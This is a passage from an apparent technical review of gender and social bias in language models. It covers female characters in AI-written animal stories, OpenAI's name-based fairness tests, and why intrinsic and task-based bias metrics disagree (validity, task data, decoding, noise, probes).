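| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 97% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 97% |
| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 75% |

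Only 513 of the stories had a female animal, while 9,673 had a male one. Female bears appeared in 8 of 3,400 stories. Mistral wrote nine female characters, all cats. A model's ranking can also depend heavily on the choice of score. Mistral had the second-lowest share of male characters overall, but the highest male share among characters with a gender.

The paper reports that the models were six times less likely than people to create a female character, but this compares all the models' stories with people's river stories. In the river stories alone, 2.8% of the models' animals were female, about a fifth of the 13.4% in people's stories. The models also wrote fewer male animals than people did (31.6% against 39.8%) because they used neutral language more often. They still wrote about 11 males for each female, compared with about 3 for people.

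In UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), Melanie Walsh, the study's senior author, suggests that AI companies use neutral language to avoid gender bias. This is plausible, but the researchers had no access to the companies' training methods. English speakers also often call an animal "it", and 64% of the birds in people's stories had no gender either.

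This result is almost the reverse of what Chen and colleagues found in chat models' stories about occupations, where most characters were female. The two studies used different models, but the contrast is large enough to take seriously. If chat training caused that shift towards women, its effect may not carry over to a story about a bear. Lum and colleagues would have missed this too, because their bedtime stories also specified the character's future job.

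The researchers directly observed a representational harm, the near-absence of female characters, but left its effect on children to future work. Such an effect would most obviously harm girls, who would rarely hear about a character like themselves, though boys would hear the same stories. The researchers also used their own short prompts, not requests from parents, and didn't test Google's Gemini Storybook, the illustrated story tool they cite as an example of actual use.

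### When the chatbot knows the user's name

In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, OpenAI researchers Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) took 1.1 million opening messages from ChatGPT users and had six OpenAI models answer them as if the user had a different name. ChatGPT can access a user's name if it has stored the name from an earlier chat or the user has entered it in the settings. At the time, it had access to the name in about 15% of a user's chats.

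One request asked for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Sending the first kind of answer to Mary and the second to John would follow a stereotype. But a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a single pair of answers could differ by chance. Eloundou and colleagues therefore used a net rate:

1. Generate answers to the same message for a female name and a male name.
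2. Show both to GPT-4o without revealing which name received which answer. Ask whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype, and if so, which way round.
3. Subtract the share of pairs that reverse the stereotype from the share that follow it.

Suppose the model suggests engineering to John 60% of the time and to Mary 50% of the time, and otherwise suggests education. A random pair follows the stereotype 30% of the time (0.6 × 0.5) and reverses it 20% of the time (0.4 × 0.5), so the net rate is 10%. If the model suggested each field to each name half the time, both rates would be 25% and the net rate would be zero.

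For gender, the net rate was below 0.1% on a random sample of messages for every model. It was highest when users asked for a story, at more than 2% for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and under 1% for the others. The researchers found no significant difference in answer quality by gender or race. In a million pairs, a rate of 0.1% would still mean 1,000 more that follow a stereotype than reverse it. Users wouldn't notice, because each sees only one answer.

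The rates depended on where the name came from and on the model's stage of training. For GPT-4o mini, they were about twice as high when the name came from stored memories as when it came from the settings, possibly because the settings came with an instruction to ignore the user's profile unless it was directly relevant. The stage of training had a larger effect. Across 19 tasks chosen partly because they showed bias, four models' final versions had rates roughly 3 to 12 times lower than the versions before reinforcement learning, the last main stage of training. A score from the earlier version would have greatly overstated the bias that users encountered.

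The researchers compared GPT-4o's judgements of public chats with people's judgements of the same chats. The correlation was 0.86 for gender stereotypes, but only 0.75 for stereotypes about Asian users, 0.67 for Black users and 0.34 for Hispanic users. The low rates reported for racial stereotypes are therefore less trustworthy than the rates for gender. Even the 0.86 may overstate how well GPT-4o agrees with people, because the 50 pairs of answers covered the full range of scores, whereas most ordinary pairs score close to zero and are harder to rank.

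The study found small differences in the answers a model would give to different users. Any harm, such as narrower career advice, would fall on those users, but the researchers generated the answers for the experiment and say they can't determine the real-world effects. Like tests that only name a group, the study misses any bias triggered by how people write.

OpenAI said in *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) that the method had become part of its standard evaluations. It also included first-person fairness evaluations in the system cards, or safety reports, that it published with GPT-5.5 (2026) and GPT-5.6.

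A low score on this test is weak evidence that the content all users receive is unbiased. GPT-4o had a net rate below 1% for stories, yet only 2.8% of its animal stories had a female character. If John and Mary both ask for a story about a bear and both get a male bear, the user-name test records no bias.

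## Why the two kinds of metric disagree

Intrinsic and task-based scores disagree for several reasons, some with much better evidence than others. There is fairly good experimental evidence that the scores often measure different things under the same name, and that fine-tuning data can teach a model new biases. Sentence context and the method of choosing words also clearly change how much bias reaches the output, but it's less certain how often they change which model looks fairest. Noise must hide some real links between the scores, though nobody knows how many. The least tested explanation is a 2026 theory of why group differences that are obvious in artificial sentence pairs become hard to detect in ordinary text.

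### Different biases under one name

Researchers cannot measure bias directly. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) borrow a distinction from the social sciences between a construct, the concept researchers care about, and its operationalisation, the procedure that turns it into a number. One of their examples is American software that selects patients for extra care. The construct was how much care a patient needed, but the software predicted how much the patient would cost to treat. Black patients had less access to care, so they cost less than white patients with similar needs. In one such system, only 18% of the selected patients were Black.

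A bias metric also has a construct and an operationalisation. With WEAT, the construct might be gender stereotypes about work, and the operationalisation is the relative closeness of four word lists. WinoBias has what sounds like the same construct, but operationalises it as a gap in performance between two sets of sentences. Construct validity is how well a score measures what it is said to measure. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects, four of which are especially useful here.

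| Kind of validity | What to check | Application to bias scores |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the procedure cover the whole construct? | WEAT's career list contains "salary" and "office" but not "nurse" or "farmer" |
| Discriminant | Does the score also pick up something else? | A CrowS-Pairs score rises if a model knows that poor people have little money |
| Convergent | Does the score agree with sound measures of the same construct? | Two tests of stereotypes about jobs should rank models similarly |
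| Predictive | Does the score predict related outcomes that aren't part of it? | An intrinsic score should predict how often a system misses female surgeons |

If WEAT and WinoBias measure the same thing, a correlation near zero means that at least one of them measures it badly. But if WEAT measures stereotypes about mathematics and art while WinoBias measures stereotypes about farmers and secretaries, the same correlation is no evidence against either. Matching the word lists made the correlation with coreference errors very high, so the mismatch in words probably explains much of the disagreement on coreference. It explains less of the disagreement on hate speech detection, where matching the lists raised the correlation only a little.

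A high correlation can be misleading too. Jacobs and Wallach warn that two tools for predicting crime may agree only because both count arrests instead of crimes. The near-perfect correlations under prompting could be misleading for a similar reason, since both scores came from WinoBias sentences. Any fault in those sentences would affect both scores and could make them agree more closely.

Even a valid score may not be proportional to the amount of bias. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues, 2022) compares bias tests to an arithmetic test with three hard problems. A child who solves two isn't twice as good at arithmetic as a child who solves one, and the test can't distinguish a beginner from an average pupil because both will score zero. Similarly, a bias test may separate extreme models well but moderate ones badly. Two valid tests that work best in different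 ranges could then correlate poorly.

Scores can diverge even when they are computed from the same word vectors. Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, compared three formulas for a word's gender bias. Two measure the word's position relative to a gender pair such as "father" and "mother", and the third counts male-leaning and female-leaning words among the word's 100 nearest neighbours. Across words, the formulas correlated at 0.84 to 0.92. But for most individual words, they agreed poorly on how the score changed from one gender pair to another. A study that uses only a few words or pairs could therefore get different results by switching formulas.

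Van der Wal and colleagues think the field can make progress without a single definition of bias, since psychologists study intelligence without agreeing on a definition of it. But they ask researchers to state which construct they mean. That would at least prevent people from treating a result about school subjects as a failed prediction about jobs.

### What the task data adds

A fine-tuned system can get its bias from both pre-training and the task data. Suppose its performance gap equals a tenth of its pre-trained bias plus 15 points from the task data. Models with pre-trained biases of 10, 20 and 30 would have gaps of 16, 17 and 18 points. Debiasing the third model from 30 to 10 would remove two thirds of its intrinsic bias but reduce its gap by only two points. Similarly, Steed and colleagues found that debiasing RoBERTa hardly changed its performance gaps.

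In this example, the intrinsic scores and the gaps still correlate perfectly, because the task data adds the same amount to every model's gap. So task data that affects every model equally can explain why debiasing often fails, but not why correlations across models are low. Correlations would be low only if the data affected some models more than others, or if the remaining differences between models were small compared with the noise. If the gaps varied by three points from one training run to the next, one-point differences between models would go unnoticed.

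The evidence that task data matters is strong for classifiers. RoBERTa had almost the same pattern of gaps when it started from random weights, and debiased models can relearn stereotypes from gender information that debiasing leaves in place. But further training doesn't always override a model's earlier biases. Sivakumar and colleagues compared the word probabilities of Mistral and Falcon before and after instruction tuning. The tuning reduced the bias somewhat, but the biases before and after had a correlation above 0.98 across jobs. One possible reason is that general instructions contain far less information about who does which job than thousands of biographies of nurses and surgeons do.

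Task data may also explain why correlations are weak after fine-tuning but strong after prompting. Another possible cause is that the prompting study matched its metrics much more closely than most of the fine-tuning studies did. Researchers could separate the two causes by prompting and fine-tuning the same chat model for the same task, then scoring both versions in the same way.

### When the sentence settles the answer

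The words "the nurse is" provide little context, so a model has to rely mostly on what it has learned about nurses. A longer sentence may contain the answer, and a model that processes it correctly can answer without using the stereotype. Sivakumar and colleagues scored WinoBias sentences that can be resolved by grammar separately from those that depend on meaning. The table shows each model's average bias across jobs, using prompts without worked examples.

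| Model and test | Depends on meaning | Grammar settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, word probabilities | 38.4% | 5.6% |
| Llama 3 70B, prompted answers | 17.1% | 2.7% |
| Falcon 40B, word probabilities | 39.7% | 19.2% |
| Falcon 40B, prompted answers | 45.4% | 11.0% |

The two models' word probabilities were almost equally biased when grammar didn't indicate the answer, but when it did, Falcon's bias was more than three times the other model's. A test that measures only associations could therefore give both models the same score, even though Falcon makes more gendered errors in unambiguous sentences. The difference seems to come from how well each model uses grammar, which such a test doesn't measure.

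Prompting also raised Falcon's bias from 39.7% to 45.4% on the sentences that depend on meaning and lowered it from 19.2% to 11.0% on the others, so the overall average barely changed. The number of a task's inputs that contain a clear answer can therefore affect whether an intrinsic score overstates or understates the bias in that task.

This is good evidence that context matters in coreference. Context may also be why Chilean surnames made so little difference to the models' decisions about applicants. A direct test would be to remove the other information from the applications piece by piece and see whether the surnames began to matter.

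### From a probability to a choice

Decoding turns a model's probabilities into words. If "he" has a probability of 0.55 and "she" 0.45, sampling from those probabilities produces "he" 55% of the time, while always choosing the more likely word produces "he" every time. Sampling at a lower temperature gives a rate in between.

| Probability of "he" | Sampling | Sampling at temperature 0.5 | Always the likelier word |
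|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 45% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.55 | 55% | 60% | 100% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 99.7% | 100% |

A translation system that must pick a gender for a doctor in a Basque sentence usually outputs only its highest-scoring translation. It will make every such doctor a man whether the masculine has a probability of 0.55 or 0.95. A developer could reduce the probability from 0.95 to 0.55, a large improvement on an intrinsic metric, without changing any translations. Reducing it by another 0.10 would make every doctor a woman, because the output changes only when the probability crosses 0.5.

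Most translation systems use beam search, which keeps several partial translations at each step and outputs the one with the highest overall score. *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation* (Roberts, Liang and colleagues, 2020) compared beam search with sampling in translations from German to English. Where "she" was correct, sampling produced it 35% of the time and beam search only 4%. But the researchers had stopped training the beam-search model after a third of one pass through the data, so that both systems would have the same BLEU score. Some of the difference may come from this undertraining.

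The results for fully trained models are more convincing. Beam search and lower temperatures shifted the pronouns towards whichever gender was more common in the training data. This was the masculine in English and the feminine in German, where *sie* can also mean "they" or "you". Both methods evidently favour common words, so they favour masculine words only where those are more common.

Changing the search can also reduce errors. In *First the Worst*, Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2021) made beam search keep candidates with different genders, then reranked them using clues to gender in the source sentence. This raised accuracy on WinoMT strongly for three language pairs without retraining. The models could evidently already produce many of the right translations, but the usual search didn't select them.

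The most detailed evidence comes from diffusion language models, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps instead of writing from left to right. *Who Gets Unmasked?* (Che, Haque and colleagues, 2026) found that the diffusion model LLaDA assigned a 66% probability to a story's manager being a woman, but only 21% of the stories it wrote with default settings had a female manager.

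The first of two effects comes from how LLaDA fills in blanks. At each step, it draws a word for every blank but keeps only the words with the highest probabilities. If it draws "she" where "he" was more likely, it is less likely to keep "she" and may draw "he" next time. This multiplied the odds of the more likely option by about 2.3, enough to lower the other option's chance from 40% to 22%. But this effect alone would have raised the share of female managers from 66% to about 82%.

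The reversal must therefore come mainly from the order in which LLaDA fills the blanks. It starts with the words it predicts with the most confidence, and those words tended to make a male protagonist more likely before any pronoun appeared. To check this, Che and colleagues took stories for which the model had given men and women similar probabilities. They started some in LLaDA's usual order and others in random order, then finished all of them in random order. The protagonist was male in 69% of the stories started in the usual order and 49% of those started in random order. Filling more blanks per step, which makes the model faster, strengthened the shift towards men.

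Left-to-right models don't have this problem, since sampling at a temperature of 1 reproduces their probabilities exactly. In Qwen2.5 7B, always taking the most likely word raised the share of female protagonists only from 78.6% to 81.7%. But this share is an average over 60 occupations, which can hide larger changes in individual occupations. If half the jobs had 80% women and half had 20%, always taking the more likely gender would leave the average at 50% while completely segregating the jobs by gender.

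Studies of temperature in chat models give mixed results. *Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested stereotypes from Nepal and found that raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased agreement with biased statements from 0.36 to 0.43, but bias in the models' own completions didn't change linearly with temperature. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026), higher temperatures weakened the link between GPT-OSS-20B's pronouns and cultural stereotypes when no earlier pronoun had suggested a gender. With relevant context, temperature had no consistent effect. *DIF* (2025) took the most common of three answers to each question and found that changing the temperature mostly added noise.

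The causal evidence about decoding is unusually good, because researchers can change the decoding method without changing the model. But they found the large effects in translation systems and diffusion models. It isn't clear how often the decoding method changes which of two ordinary chatbots is more biased.

### Links hidden by noise

Two metrics can measure exactly the same bias and still correlate weakly if their scores are noisy. The reliability of a score is the share of its variation that reflects real differences, in this case between models. *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives Spearman's attenuation formula for the effect of noise:

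observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first score × reliability of the second)

If two metrics had a true correlation of 0.8 and reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, their observed correlation would be 0.8 × √0.30, or about 0.44, just below the 0.456 needed for significance with 19 models, according to UConn's *r Critical Value Table*. A study like the one by Cao and colleagues would therefore miss this strong correlation slightly more often than it would detect it. With the 12 models they used for generated text, the chance of detecting it falls to about 30%. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 40 models.

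The reliabilities in this example are invented but realistic, since the two best of the ten bias audits were about this reliable and others were far less so. For intrinsic scores, Du and colleagues trained 32 embeddings on the same text with different random seeds and found reliabilities above 0.6 for most words. That figure measures how consistently one word scores against different gender pairs, not how reliably the metric would distinguish between models.

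A metric can be good at detecting bias but poor at ranking models. *The reliability paradox* describes a similar problem in psychology, where tasks that produce a robust effect in nearly everyone often fail to measure differences between people reliably. If almost every language model associates nurses with women, a test will find the association every time, but the differences between models may be smaller than the measurement error.

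Researchers can't simply correct old results by dividing by the square root in the formula. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* tested this correction in a simulation with a true correlation of 0.80. The corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, although no correlation can exceed 1. Using more models and longer tests is safer.

Noise pulls correlations towards zero, so it can't explain the moderate negative correlation that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found in Spanish hate speech detection, unless that result was a fluke. When Katô and Miyao used words from the task, the correlation with coreference errors reached 0.91. By the formula, each score must have had a reliability of about 0.83 or higher in that experiment. The same scores might be much less reliable for a set of models that hardly differ in bias.

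### The same pattern at a different size

A model can show the same pattern of bias across jobs in two tests, but the size of the bias can differ. Here are invented scores for two models, with negative numbers for jobs that lean female and positive numbers for jobs that lean male.

| Job | Model A, intrinsic | Model A, task | Model B, intrinsic | Model B, task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | −60 | −12 | −30 | −24 |
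| Librarian | −30 | −6 | −15 | −12 |
| Mechanic | 60 | 12 | 30 | 24 |
| Average size | 50 | 10 | 25 | 20 |

Within each model, the intrinsic and task scores have a correlation of exactly 1. But model A looks twice as biased as model B on the intrinsic metric and half as biased in the task, because a fifth of model A's bias reaches the task, compared with four fifths of model B's. The correlation across jobs doesn't depend on this fraction, since multiplying all of a model's task scores by the same positive number leaves the correlation unchanged.

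Real models differ in the same way. When Sivakumar and colleagues included three worked examples in the prompt, the average bias in the models' answers was 51% of the bias in word probabilities for Llama 3 70B, 70% for Llama 3 8B, 86% for Mistral and 92% for Falcon. This is why Llama 3 8B looked more biased than Falcon in word probabilities but less biased in prompted answers, even though each model's pattern of bias across jobs was nearly the same on both tests.

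The example reconciles findings that seem to contradict each other, but it doesn't explain why one model passes on more of its bias than another. Llama 3 70B probably passes on less because it uses context better, given its low scores when grammar settles the answer. Decoding and safety training could also change the fraction of bias that a model passes on. Measuring that fraction for many models, and then varying one of these factors at a time, would be more informative than another correlation across jobs.

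### Obvious in pairs, faint in ordinary text

Many intrinsic tests compare sentences that differ only in a group word, such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", but most text that people give a model doesn't mention anyone's gender, race or religion. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) develops a mathematical theory of how this difference affects probes trained to identify a group from a model's representations.

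They score a probe by its AUC. This is the chance that, given one text from each group, the probe puts them in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1. In the theory, a share α of the texts contain a group word, and the rest are neutral and fall midway between the two groups. The distance between the groups' average representations, measured relative to the spread within each group, is s. The best possible AUC is then:

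AUC = α² Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α) Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which is close to 1 when the groups are far apart. Suppose the groups are far apart and 30% of the texts contain a group word. In 9% of pairs, both texts contain one, and the probe orders them correctly. In 42%, only one text does, and the probe still orders them correctly because the neutral text falls between the two groups. In the other 49%, neither does, and the probe is right half the time. The best AUC is therefore 0.09 + 0.42 + 0.245, or about 0.755, however clearly the model separates the groups.

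Hai and Li tested this on six models, including GPT-2, BERT and Qwen2.5 7B, for gender, race, religion and age. When every sentence contained a group word, the AUC was 1.000 in all 24 cases. When 30% of 300 sentences contained a group word, the AUC was between 0.67 and 0.73, a little below the theoretical maximum.

The theory also implies that an audit is likely to find nothing if too few of its texts contain a group word. When the groups are far apart, the limit is a share of about 1.645/√(3n), where n is the number of texts, which is 5.5% for 300 texts and 1.7% for 3,000. At that share, even the best probe has only a 50% chance of a significant result. If an audit below this limit finds nothing, its sample was too small to show that the model is unbiased.

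Two things could contribute to the disagreement between the metrics. If every model scores 1.000 on a test, the test can't rank them, so its scores can't correlate with those of any other metric. A model may also represent group words very clearly, but this may matter little in a task whose inputs rarely contain those words. That would fit the finding that removing a gender direction from RoBERTa hardly changed its errors on biographies without pronouns.

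However, the theory concerns whether a probe can detect a group word, which isn't the same as bias. Any competent model has to distinguish "man" from "woman", so an AUC of 1.000 isn't evidence of a stereotype. Hai and Li came closer to measuring bias in an experiment where they trained a probe on sentences with gender words and then applied it to sentences about 16 jobs without gender words. The probe separated stereotypically male jobs from stereotypically female ones with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.87, depending on the model. This result contradicts the theory's assumption that neutral texts carry no information about the group. When the researchers made the labels of neutral texts follow stereotypes, the formula no longer held.

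The more realistic sentences were still templates, and the study didn't compare any probe score with a task-based metric. Hai and Li describe the link to behaviour as an open question. To test it, researchers could measure s for a large set of models and check whether s predicts the models' performance gaps, first on inputs full of group words and then on ordinary text. If the theory explains the disagreement, s should predict the gaps less accurately as group words become rarer.
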